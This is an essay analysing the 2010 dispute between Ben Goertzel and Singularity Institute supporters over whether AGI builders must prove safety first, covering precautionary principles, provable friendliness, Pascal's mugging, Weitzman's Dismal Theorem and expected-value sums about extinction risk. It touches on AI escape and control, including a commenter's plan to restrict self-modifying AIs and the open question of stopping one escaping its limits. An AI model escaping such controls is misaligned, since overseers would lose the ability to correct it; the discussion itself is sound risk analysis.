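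Hanson did try to go beyond choosing examples by listing features that make one competitor more likely to pull far ahead of the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and features that hold the leader back, such as leaks of information. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity to it. This got them further than the examples had, because people can investigate whether AI projects leak their secrets, but not whether AGI is "really" a tool or a brain.

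Yudkowsky knew that his evidence was thin. He wrote that if he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Without such evidence, someone who can't choose between the two reference classes could divide her belief between them. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to resemble a tool company, with no real chance of a hard takeoff, or the first human brains, with a 60% chance. Her prior is then 30%. If she becomes 90% sure that AGI will resemble a tool company, her prior falls to 6%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how she thinks an AGI would work, which is what she had hoped to learn from the reference class.

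## Should builders have to show that a system is safe before running it?

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed about how an AGI would work, but people can sometimes agree on a rule for handling something even when they disagree about how dangerous it is. The Institute's defenders proposed that anyone who wants to switch on a machine that might rapidly improve itself should first have to show it is safe.

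In the LessWrong thread about *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, one commenter used drug testing to explain why builders might have to show that a system is safe before running it. Nobody asks a drug company for a formal proof that a new drug is harmless, because the company can give it to rats and find out. But suppose most possible drugs were poisonous, and giving one to a rat, or even simulating it in detail on a computer, could poison every living thing. The company would then need to know the drug was safe before the first test.

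Another commenter separated two kinds of danger. If someone might use an invention to destroy the world, people can still build it and control who uses it. If the invention might destroy the world just by existing, controlling who uses it doesn't help. The commenter compared the first worry to nuclear weapons and the second to the idea that a nuclear reaction might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. Goertzel mostly worried about bad people using AGI, which the police might be able to prevent, while the Institute's supporters worried about the machine itself.

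The argument holds for any machine that could do irreversible harm the first time it runs, but it doesn't establish which machines those are. Nobody expects the makers of a chess program to prove that it is safe, so the critics keep part of the burden of proof even under their own rule. They have to give a reason for treating OpenCog like the imaginary drug.

### What the Institute itself asked for

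The harshest demands came from people who didn't speak for the Institute. An anonymous commenter on Goertzel's blog made the comparison with the Holocaust. Goertzel guessed in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that this person had no direct connection to the Institute. He added that others had made similar comments on the blog and by email.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that would make an AI benevolent. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that he used to argue with individual people who wanted to build AGI. He more or less convinced one of them that he had to take Friendly AI into account and couldn't just evolve a program towards the right score. In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at the AI proposals he had made in 1997 and saw how foolish they had been.

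Demands for a formal proof from him or the Institute are harder to find. One LessWrong member who thought a proof was necessary looked in a long Institute document on Friendly AI and found nothing specific about proving a system friendly before launch. The member wondered whether the idea had come from somewhere else, but thought it followed from the Institute's premises. The member reasoned that if a machine might improve itself explosively as soon as it runs, its builders have to check it without running it, and could think of no way to do that except a proof.

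Another member thought Yudkowsky wanted people to understand morality and human values well enough before they built an AI. The member compared this to fixing a badly written program by working out how the whole program operates and finding the original mistake. This takes longer than changing the line that seems to cause the fault until the fault goes away, but it is less likely to create a new one. On this reading, mathematical proof had the narrower purpose of letting the machine make sure that its values survived when it rewrote its own code.

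Goertzel's phrase "provably non-dangerous AGI" therefore probably overstated what Yudkowsky was asking for. But Goertzel had added "or something closely analogous" to his definition, and the commenters on his blog did demand certainty.

The Institute applied the rule to itself. One commenter quoted an earlier statement that it existed to build a Friendly AI, because someone had to. Another commenter said its goal was only to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly, whoever built it. Either way, it had put off practical work on AGI until the theory was ready.

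### The precautionary and proactionary principles

Governments and campaigners had been arguing about similar rules for decades, mostly over pollution. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require people to act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This doesn't require a builder to prove anything. Applied to AGI, it would support funding safety research while the odds of harm are unknown. Goertzel could have accepted that, since he called AGI ethics a "Very Important Problem" and was glad the Institute existed.

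The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) describes the January 1998 meeting that produced the strong version of the precautionary principle. The 32 participants, including scientists, treaty negotiators and activists, agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established. They also agreed that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Goertzel's critics wanted something very close to this.

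The participants complained that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult job of proving afterwards what had hurt them. This complaint is even stronger when applied to human extinction. The threat of a lawsuit gives a factory owner a reason to be careful, but no one would be left to sue the builder of a machine that had killed everybody, so the builder could only be made to answer for the risk beforehand.

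Max More took the opposite view. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a 2004 transhumanist conference, puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions, because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. More thought that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely, they would have had no X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water. In *Fatal to the Future* (2010), which he posted two months before the dispute over OpenCog, he included machine intelligence among the technologies the precautionary principle would prevent. He complained that activists only had to raise questions about a possible harm, and inventors then had to spend time and money answering them.

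People in the 2010 dispute mostly argued for these rules without citing them. Nobody in the LessWrong thread mentioned Rio or Wingspread, but one commenter recommended More's series on the "perils of precaution", which includes *Fatal to the Future*. Goertzel didn't cite More in his 2010 post, though he did in his review of Bostrom five years later.

More mainly argued that people learn by acting. In 1999 a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and More thought the American drug regulator overreacted and set the field back by years. In his view, it could have added safeguards or made sure that volunteers understood the risks, without halting so much research. He may have been right, but doctors could learn from the death only because they and nearly all their patients were still alive.

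Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowing and acting* (2013) contrasts people who want to act and fix problems along the way with people who want to resolve problems before acting. Most of More's examples suit the first approach. If a new crop turns out to cause allergies, farmers can stop planting it. The Institute's supporters were talking about a mistake that nobody would be around to fix, so successful repairs elsewhere don't refute their argument, though they are a good reason not to require that every new technology be proven safe first.

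Goertzel saw in that review that his opponents could use More's principle too. It allows restrictions where a possible harm has both "significant probability and severity", and a 10% chance of extinction would surely pass that test. More also told decision-makers to put irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones, which supports the Institute's case. But he told them to put immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, which in 2010 supported Goertzel's.

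### What would a proof of safety prove?

Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions. He suggested that a provably safe AGI might be one whose safety follows from a proof plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He added that this party could be the overwhelming majority of scientists, or the Institute itself. He was teasing, but someone would have to approve the assumptions behind any proof of safety, and the Institute's supporters hadn't said who should.

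Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a system safe, even if everyone agreed on the assumptions. The proof would be about an ideal mathematical computer, but the real computer would be a physical object, and physicists sometimes change their minds about the laws of physics. He also thought that any machine with great general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, and he believed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public. But GOLEM would need far too much computing power for anyone to build it.

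The point about unpredictability is weaker than it sounds, because a proof of safety only has to rule out disastrous behavior, not predict everything a machine does. Nobody can predict which moves a strong chess program will make, since anyone who could would play as well as the program, but a programmer can still prove that it will only make legal moves.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2006 that friendliness was unprovable. A blogger who cites Legg in *On the Possible Futility of Friendly AI Research* sees no way to prove that a superintelligent system would be friendly "everywhere and always". The best-known mathematical support for such doubts is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can determine correctly, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Later mathematicians extended this to nearly every question about what programs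 do, so no test can correctly sort all programs into friendly and unfriendly ones.

But builders need to check only one program, not sort all of them, and they can write it so that checking is possible. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. Turing's result is therefore a problem for someone who builds an AGI first and looks for a proof later. It doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's approach, in which builders design the machine from the start so that they can understand it.

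Goertzel's best reason was that nobody knows how to write the specification. The rules of chess define "legal" exactly, but "safe" and "friendly" have no such definition. He thought people know their values mostly through habit, feeling and experience, and that an AGI would learn them best by spending time with people, which is poorly suited to proof. Goertzel and Pitt cite Legg on this difficulty, and add that a proof might also need a formal description of the machine's surroundings, though physicists don't yet have a complete theory. Better mathematicians or computers could make the proof easier to find, but they wouldn't help much if nobody could say exactly what to prove.

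A proof could also contain a mistake, as Karnofsky told the Institute in 2012 and a LessWrong contributor repeated in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. The contributor noted that Yudkowsky had written a lot about treating mathematical ideas as uncertain. If they are uncertain, even a proof gives only a high degree of confidence, and people still have to decide how much confidence is enough.

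### Could anything less than a proof be enough?

One LessWrong member thought that a good outcome was a small target and that anything short of a proof had roughly no chance of hitting it, but didn't explain why. Yudkowsky later gave a better reason for wanting mathematical rigour, which was to avoid a design in which the machine's goals had a separate chance of going wrong every time it changed itself. He said that Friendly AI was not about perfect safety.

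Suppose an AGI changes its own code many times, and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals. After a thousand changes, the goals have a 99.9% chance of being intact. After a million, the chance is about 37%, and after ten million it is less than one in 20,000. A builder who tested the first thousand versions would probably see nothing wrong. If the machine accepted only changes that it could prove would preserve its goals, the danger wouldn't build up in this way, because a valid proof holds no matter how many changes came before.

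This is a strong argument, but it assumes that the risk stays the same at every step. A more intelligent machine might be better at checking its successors. If the first change carried a 1% risk and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the goals would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of changes. Nobody in 2010 knew whether the risk would stay constant or fall. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow and to stay closely involved in them, which would help if the later stages are safer.

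Such a proof also would not show that the builders had chosen good goals. A machine that perfectly preserves its goals will preserve any mistake in them too. To find the mistake, the builders would need judgement and evidence as well as mathematics.

### Is a standard that nobody can meet a ban?

One LessWrong commenter thought that if Goertzel was right that friendliness could not be proved, the case against his project got stronger. The commenter argued that anyone who believes such a proof is probably impossible should not work on AGI at all, and that Goertzel pretty much needed to prove that no such proof exists to justify going ahead. The commenter suspected that Goertzel was trying to justify his own work.

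The first point is fair. If nobody can make a system safe, that isn't a reason to run it. The demand for a proof that safety can't be proved is much less reasonable, and meeting it wouldn't settle anything, because Goertzel could produce that proof and still not have shown that building AGI was a good idea.

A rule that nobody can satisfy has the same effect as a ban. *The Precautionary Principle: An Impossible Burden of Proof for New Products*, a paper about food regulation, explains that the principle began as a way for regulators to stop particular kinds of contamination without waiting for conclusive evidence. People then applied it to new foods and asked companies to establish the "absence of harm" with certainty, which no company can do for any food.

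If nobody can ever prove that an AGI is safe, requiring proof before running one amounts to a permanent ban, which would cover the Institute's own machine too. The Institute had in mind a pause, because it hoped that people would eventually be able to meet its standard. This doesn't refute the Institute's supporters, since some things ought to be banned, but it does mean they have to argue for a ban. People who propose a ban usually have to say how long it should last, who will enforce it and what people will lose. They can skip those questions if they ask only for proof of safety, because that seems to be no more than ordinary care.

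Safety standards can be demanding but stop short of proof. Airliners carry passengers although nobody has proved that they won't crash. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can meet this standard because they understand their materials and can test the parts, and because investigators have learned from earlier crashes. AGI builders had little of this in 2010, but aviation shows that people can ask for far more than a builder's confidence without asking for the impossible.

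Goertzel and Pitt asked for much less than that. They wanted to make AGI systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". A machine with a 75% chance of being friendly would probably qualify, though nobody would board an aeroplane that had a 25% chance of crashing. They offered this as an aim for research, not as a rule about when to switch a machine on, but they didn't suggest a stricter rule for that. They also thought it impossible to estimate how far their methods would improve the odds, so a builder who followed their advice couldn't tell whether he had reached even this goal.

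One LessWrong member took a position between the two sides. The member didn't think a complete proof of safety was feasible, because nobody had managed one for anything nearly so complex, and a proof that long would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But AI researchers seemed to publish everything and take no safety precautions, so the member thought they should move toward proof, even if they never got there.

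### The cost of waiting

People who want builders to wait have to consider those who would die in the meantime, which was the serious point of Goertzel's joke about his grandmother. A commenter in the LessWrong thread put deaths worldwide at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If AGI would prevent most of them, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than almost any war. But the delay would be justified if it gave people a good enough chance of avoiding a disaster that would kill everyone.

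Other dangers also continue while people wait. "Why safety is not safe", a 2009 LessWrong post, argued that humanity's present course doesn't look stable in the long run, so rapid innovation may be the only thing that prevents extinction. This is a good reason to count the risk of waiting, but how much that risk matters depends on how big the other dangers are. Toby Ord later estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, so at a steady rate twenty years of waiting would expose people to a risk of less than 1%. If twenty years of research lowered the risk from AGI by five percentage points, waiting would still be safer, unless the other dangers were much greater than Ord thought.

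The most worrying objection was that somebody less careful would finish first. One LessWrong commenter described the problem as a U-shaped curve, in which builders with too little rigour would cause a disaster and those with too much would lose to a less rigorous team. The commenter complained that arguments for the Institute's approach had ignored how long it would take.

Another member of the thread replied that building a superintelligence you don't want has the same consequences as letting somebody else build one you don't want. Whether this reply works depends on how risky each team's machine would be. Suppose a careful team could finish first by rushing, with a 50% risk of disaster. Taking two more years would reduce that risk to 10%, but would leave a 60% chance that a rival finishes first. If the rival's machine also carries a 50% risk, the total risk from waiting is 34%, so the team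 should wait. If the rival's machine carries a 90% risk, the total is 58%, so the team should rush. A rival therefore justifies rushing only if the team believes its own hurried machine would be much safer than the rival's, which most teams probably find easy to believe.

One commenter proposed that a project could stay ahead of reckless ones without taking the worst risk by building capable AIs but not letting them modify themselves freely until it had a proof of friendliness. The AIs could help find the proof. The commenter thought that such a project, with a lead of about a year over a reckless one, would be safer than a project that refused to build any AGI without a proof. The plan depends on whether people could keep such an AI under control. When someone asked how they would stop it from escaping its limits, the commenter had no complete answer.

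The Institute's defenders also said that it was both holding back itself and trying to slow other people down by warning them of the danger. Very few people would release a machine they expected to kill everyone, so persuading them might work. If researchers found a theory of friendliness before anybody was close to AGI, they could publish it for every project to use. But a commenter warned that a campaign to ban the research would make enemies of AI researchers and companies, who had the most power to reduce the risk.

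Goertzel and Pitt argued that a ban would fail. Before some breakthrough convinced the public that AGI was coming, governments would have no clear way to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary software, and about a dozen experts at a recent workshop had failed to agree on tests for progress towards AGI. After the breakthrough, AGI would look too valuable to give up. Countries that banned it would fall behind those that didn't, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. They thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would leave the work to governments that cared less about ethics.

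They went further and recommended building advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They feared that as technical infrastructure improved, people who cared little about ethics would be able to "rush ahead with brute force approaches". They were right that brute force would matter, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s needed enormous amounts of computing power. Their advice is still risky, because it assumes that the people who hurry now will be the careful ones. Every project can claim to be careful, and if all of them hurry, they will create the race the advice was meant to avoid.

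### Putting the burden on developers in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, proposals to put the burden of proof on developers were also appearing outside comment sections. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably.

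This is close to the Wingspread rule, since the prohibition stays in place by default. It is more openly a ban than the demands of 2010 were, but it requires general agreement among scientists rather than proof. Goertzel had suggested such agreement as one possible meaning of "provably". Scientists could agree without being certain, so developers could in principle meet the standard, though a fairly small group of determined sceptics might be able to prevent a consensus in practice. The condition about public support would have appealed to Goertzel in 2010, when he objected to an "involuntary" end to the human race, though he also objected to halting development until everybody was satisfied.

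In November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The proposal puts the burden on the builder, as the Institute's defenders wanted, but divides it into stages, as when a drug company has to pass one trial before beginning the next. It also allows for Goertzel's plan of learning from early systems before deciding whether to build stronger ones.

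How strict a rule like this is depends on what "adequate" means. If it means that a company's own staff feel fairly confident, Goertzel could have met it in 2010. If it means something like the standard for airliners, perhaps no company could meet it at the higher limits, where the agreement would become a ban. An agreement would reduce the pressure to race only among the companies that joined and kept to it. In 2010 the Institute's supporters had no such agreement to offer Goertzel, so they could only ask him to stop and hope that others would too.

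## Can a small chance of extinction settle the matter?

The Institute's supporters could argue that Goertzel should stop even if his project probably wouldn't kill everyone, because extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it was too much. Two days after Goertzel posted *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a participant in the LessWrong thread about it wrote that most of the others seemed to be "falling back on" this argument, and thought it easier to defend than the Scary Idea. Someone else objected that people can imagine a trillion scary things, and that there was no reason to care about any of them without a realistic estimate of the odds.

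Jim Manzi, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute think tank, was amused by the same retreat in arguments about global warming. He described campaigners who begin by saying that, according to science, we must act or die. When shown the consensus projections, they say that the science is uncertain and we *might* die.

It takes much less evidence to show that AGI has a small chance of causing extinction than to show that it probably will. You need only one credible way for AGI to go badly to show a 1% chance of catastrophe, but to show that catastrophe is highly likely, you have to give reasons why nearly all the good outcomes won't happen. A small chance can still justify precautions, which is why people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But someone who puts the risk at 1% thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, and so rejects the Scary Idea as Goertzel defined it.

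Some people in the thread lost track of this. One of them described the Scary Idea as the view that the stakes are so high that "unlikely" isn't good enough. Goertzel had said that he didn't find catastrophe likely. That was an objection to the Scary Idea as he had defined it, but under the new definition it sounded like a concession.

### The commenter's sum

A commenter put the argument into numbers. Suppose that continuing to build AGI gains 1 unit of value if all goes well and loses 1,000,000 units if it ends the human race. Stopping to work on the theory of Friendliness gains and loses nothing. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected value of building is

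0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999.

Stopping scores 0, so it is far better. The commenter then allowed for the possibility that Goertzel was right. Suppose he thinks there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct, and that otherwise there is no danger. Building now scores

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ −99.

Stopping is still the better choice, even though the overall chance of disaster has fallen to one in 10,000. On these figures, building is worthwhile only if that chance is below about one in a million.

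The commenter concluded that Goertzel had ignored expected value. Another reader had made the same accusation before finishing the post, but withdrew it because Goertzel was mostly answering people who ignored expected value themselves. Someone in the thread also wrote that Goertzel should accept the Scary Idea unless he was certain the odds were very low. That would put nearly the whole burden of proof on him, with a standard of one in a million.

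The standard comes from payoffs the commenter made up. One reader thought a loss of a million units was thousands of times too small. Another thought a 1% chance of disaster was 100 to 1,000 times too high, but even at 0.001%, building still scores about −9. The size of the gain matters more. If a successful AGI would cure most diseases, someone might value it at 10,000 units. Building would then be worthwhile up to a risk of about 1%, and at a risk of 0.01% it would score nearly +9,900.

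### When stopping is dangerous too

The least realistic number in the calculation is the zero risk assigned to stopping, because people who stop building AGI still face wars, epidemics and other people's AGI projects. Suppose the chance of the same loss from these dangers is 0.02% without Goertzel's project, and the total chance with it is 0.01% because a good AGI would help prevent the other disasters.

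| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, if stopping is perfectly safe | 0 | 0 |
| Build | 0.01% | about −99 |
| Stop, if other dangers remain | 0.02% | −200 |

The ranking has reversed, although building is as dangerous as before. With a loss this large, the 1 unit of gain hardly matters, and the better option is nearly always the one with the lower total risk. A critic in the thread made this objection without the numbers, saying that the sum included the small harms of delay but left out the large ones, such as the possibility that delay would make an unfriendly AGI more likely.

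Commenters on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* had a harsher version of the same argument. One said that the Institute's supporters thought disaster was possible, not almost certain, and that good engineers assume the worst. When someone replied that a low enough risk becomes negligible beside other risks, the commenter asked what "low enough" meant. The commenter argued that a machine with a 99.9% chance of success has a 0.1% chance of killing everybody, which is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain, so the comparison with the Holocaust was no exaggeration.

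One participant answered that the machine might also have a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity. On average, it would then save 13 million people and kill 6.5 million, so by the same reasoning anyone who didn't switch it on would be guilty of the Holocaust. Another participant pointed out that this isn't a reason to switch it on today if more work could improve the odds.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but a machine can save everyone only if something else was going to kill them. The 0.2% therefore depends on how likely other dangers are to kill everyone, and it needs as much support as the 0.1%. The participant who had called low risks negligible ended by proposing a sensible rule that if every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction, people should choose the one with the lowest risk. Following this rule requires an estimate of the risk for every option.

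### Pascal's mugger

One reader recognised the commenter's calculation as Pascal's wager, an argument the reader had hoped not to see again after starting to spend time with atheists. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that if there is any chance God exists, the infinite happiness of heaven makes it worth living as a believer. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

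In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. To explain the number, Yudkowsky used a much smaller one that is itself a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

You would surely think the stranger was lying. But if you judge claims partly by their simplicity, as many theories of rational belief recommend, a slightly more complicated threat is only slightly less probable. The stranger can make the number of victims vastly larger by adding just a symbol or two to the threat. The probability therefore shrinks much more slowly than the number of victims grows, and the expected loss from refusing soon far exceeds five dollars. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality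 than hand over the money, but admitted he had no satisfactory account of why he shouldn't pay.

Goertzel's aliens, who were waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333, posed no such problem, because the opposite story was just as believable. One reader made the same argument about the stranger, who might equally well kill the people if you did pay. Someone replied that people keep their word a little more often than chance. With so many lives supposedly at stake, even a tiny imbalance is enough to bring the problem back. Another reader gave a more practical reason to refuse, which was that if you give in to huge invented numbers, anyone who hears about it can control you by inventing more.

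*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal thinks there might be a one in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much, since he doubts the man has it. The mugger then claims magical powers, and persuades Pascal that there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance he will keep his promise, however generous it is. He promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. At those odds the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, while the money in the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

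Pascal is more careful at first, when he lowers the probability as the promised reward grows. He gets into trouble when he agrees to a fixed probability before hearing how large the reward is. People can make a similar mistake about AGI. Someone who grants a 1% chance that an AGI will go badly wrong hasn't granted a 1% chance that it will kill everyone, so it would be unfair to multiply their 1% by the value of the whole human future.

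### Where does the 1% come from?

A LessWrong member replied that the Scary Idea was not a Pascal's mugging, because a 1% chance is far more likely than the mugger's threat. The member argued that things with a 1% chance happen quite often, and that it is prudent to consider them when a lot is at stake. The other 99% might contain further possibilities of around 1% each, which the member said people should also count. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) objected that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and huge stakes, though the real puzzle is about probabilities that seem too small to care about.

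This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk is about 1%. But it assumes that the 1% is an estimate, based on some reason to think AGI would kill people about that often. In the commenter's calculation, it was only a supposition. The further 1%, for the chance that the estimate was right, came from a rough judgement that Goertzel needed only one successful objection to defeat the argument. People also say "1%" when they mean that they can't rule something out.

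Nobody can assign a 1% chance to every frightening story they can't refute, because if only one of the stories can come true, at most 100 of them can have a 1% chance each. Anyone who assigns 1% to a story about AGI has to explain why it is more likely than a story about aliens.

There were some reasons to think the risk was not negligible. A participant mentioned a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes that put the risk of extinction from machine intelligence at 5%, though people who attend such a conference probably worry more than most. Goertzel had also conceded enough about the premises of the Scary Idea that he could hardly call 1% outlandish, and a figure below one in a million would have been much harder to defend. The charge of Pascal's mugging therefore holds against someone whose whole argument is that Goertzel can't be sure, but not against someone who argues from premises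 like these.

### Weitzman's Dismal Theorem

Another participant warned that supporters of the Institute might be tempted to treat uncertainty itself as a reason for more caution. The participant was thinking of the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued this way about climate change.

For example, suppose a town's engineers estimate that its highest flood each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If they are right, a flood 6 metres above average has a chance of about one in a billion. But if there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is really 3 metres, the chance of that flood rises to about one in 440, nearly all of it from the possibility that the engineers are wrong. A distribution has a "fat tail" when extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

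Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The extra unit is worth more if people are poor by then. Under a typical assumption, it is worth 100 times as much if they are ten times poorer. Weitzman averaged this value over all possible futures.

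If economists knew the exact spread of possible futures, and those futures followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of consumption, the average value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite. An extra unit would be extremely valuable in terrible futures, but the probability of those futures would fall faster than the value rose. In practice, economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of studies, and the true spread might be larger. When Weitzman averaged over all the possible spreads, the bell curve became a distribution with a fat tail.

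The fat tail makes the average value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In a future where consumption has fallen to about 1/485,000,000 of today's, an extra unit is worth 485 million times as much as it is today. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that future is less likely than one where consumption has fallen to about 1/22,000 of today's, by a factor with more than 60 zeros, so it adds almost nothing to the average. With a typical fat tail, it may be only about 1,000 times less likely, so it adds far more to the average than the less poor future does. Even poorer futures add still more, so the total grows without limit. More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

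People couldn't survive on 1/22,000 of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a minimum, below which civilisation ends. This makes the average finite, but the average then depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. If they value it at 100 times a year's consumption per person, roughly what economists estimate for a single life, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. As that value rises, the average rises without limit. This is the Dismal Theorem. The answer can therefore depend almost entirely on the value people place on civilisation's survival, which nobody knows.

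### Manzi's objection

Weitzman called his theorem a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle", the rule that builders and regulators had long argued over. Manzi thought this was its flaw. In The New Republic's *Why the Decision to Tackle Climate Change Isn’t as Simple*, he called Weitzman's work the strongest existing argument for a worldwide programme to cut emissions, but gave two reasons for rejecting it.

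Manzi said Weitzman was doing "armchair climate science" if he claimed to know that extreme warming had a substantial probability. Weitzman put the chance of more than 20°C of warming at about 1%, whereas the charts of the UN's climate panel went up only to 8°C. (Manzi took the 1% to be a forecast for one century, though Weitzman was looking about two centuries ahead.) If Weitzman claimed only that nobody could rule out such warming, Manzi argued, people had no principled point at which to stop cutting emissions, because any emissions carry some risk. Anyone unwilling to confiscate every car tomorrow already accepts some chance of catastrophe.

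In The New Republic's *Taking on Ezra Klein Now*, Manzi tested a statement of the precautionary principle by applying its reasoning to asteroids. The statement was roughly that we could cope with most results of a carbon tax but didn't know which results of radical climate change we could cope with. He replaced the tax with spending a quarter of the world's income on stopping asteroids, and climate change with a collision like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The reasoning worked just as well. Anyone who accepts it for one danger therefore needs a further reason not to accept it for every danger, and there isn't enough money to guard against them all.

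The participant who had brought up Weitzman on LessWrong made the same point using the examples of murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners. If not knowing the odds were a reason to spend more, we should spend the most on whatever we know least about. This objection is a little unfair to Weitzman, who based his rough estimates for the climate on 22 published studies and thought his theorem mattered only for a few dangers with potentially unlimited damage. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), stressed that the theorem held only under limited conditions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk.

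But nobody in 2010 had 22 studies of how AGI projects turn out, so anyone who used the theorem against Goertzel would be relying mainly on the part of the argument that Manzi criticised most. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous a world without AGI would be, either. If ignorance makes the expected loss from building AGI infinite, it could make the expected loss from stopping infinite too, and then comparing the two losses would not show which choice is better.

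Manzi's objection doesn't excuse people from making estimates. In Marginal Revolution's *Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008), an economics blogger replying to an earlier attack by Manzi granted that the meaning of probability is murky but said that we still have to act as if our estimates meant something. The blogger worried mainly about politics, because voters rarely accept large costs year after year to prevent something improbable, so a government would probably have to make them overestimate the danger first. If this is true, people who believe in a small chance of extinction have a reason to exaggerate it. That may help explain why supporters of the Institute so often began with "almost certain" and mentioned the weaker claim only when someone objected.

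### The size of the future

Someone in the thread replied that the talk about uncertainty was a distraction, because Weitzman's conclusion depended on how bad he assumed the end of civilisation would be. The commenter added that Bostrom had given a simpler reason to consider it very bad, which was to count everyone who might live in the future. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion lives, reducing its probability by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average.

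If only people alive today count, a one in 10,000 risk to 7 billion people amounts to 700,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in five days. If AGI would prevent most deaths, delaying it by even a week to remove that risk would do more harm than good. Someone who also counts 10 trillion future people could accept a delay of many years. The two may agree about the odds and still disagree about whether Goertzel should wait. The person who gave this answer noted that people can reject the larger total by limiting how much they would sacrifice for future generations, and evidence about AGI can't prove them wrong.

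The mugger's argument can also rest on the possibility of a very large future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub. He doesn't need to appeal to magic this time, because there are plausible reasons to think that the future could be enormous and that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting it.

Counting every future person doesn't settle whether to build AGI, because extinction destroys the same future whether it comes from Goertzel's machine, somebody else's or a virus. A larger future makes it more important to choose the safer option, but we still have to work out which option that is. The same person pointed out that we have to divide our attention among many dangers, and so must ask how much working against each one would reduce the total risk. Weitzman had suggested that catastrophic warming was a greater danger than all the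 others together, which this person found implausible.

### What the supporters would still have to show

The Institute's supporters can drop the words "highly likely" if they use an expected-value argument, but they still have to show that the world would be safer if Goertzel stopped. Suppose he has a one in 1,000 chance of building the first AGI, and if he doesn't, someone else will build one that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If his would have a 10% chance, his stopping lowers the total risk by one in 20,000. On the commenter's payoffs, that is worth 50 units, far more than the 1 unit he would give up. But if his would have only a 2.5% chance, his stopping raises the total risk by one in 40,000, which loses 25 units. The supporters could show that AGI is very dangerous and still not know which of these cases they were in.

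Goertzel would have to make the same comparison. He couldn't defend his project just by saying that catastrophe was unlikely, since a 2.5% chance is unlikely but might still be much too high.

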